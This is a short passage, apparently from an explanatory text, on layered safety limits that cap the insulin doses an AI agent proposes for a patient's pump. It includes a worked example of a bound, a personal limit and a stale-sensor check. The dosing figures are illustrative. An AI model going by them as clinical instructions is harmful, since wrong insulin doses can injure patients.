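The fallback needs as much care as the limit. Stopping insulin is sensible for a short time when glucose is low, but not for many hours. If the sensor fails while glucose is steady, keeping the preset background rate is usually better than stopping insulin.

Suppose the agent proposes 5 units for A at a reading of 220. The outer bound reduces the dose to 3. The readings are sound, and A's past doses indicate a sensitivity between 40 and 60, so the personal limit is 2.5 units. The pump delivers 2.5 units, and A's glucose falls to 95. If the last six readings had all been 220, the second check would have failed, and the pump would have given no correction until someone tested A's glucose by hand.
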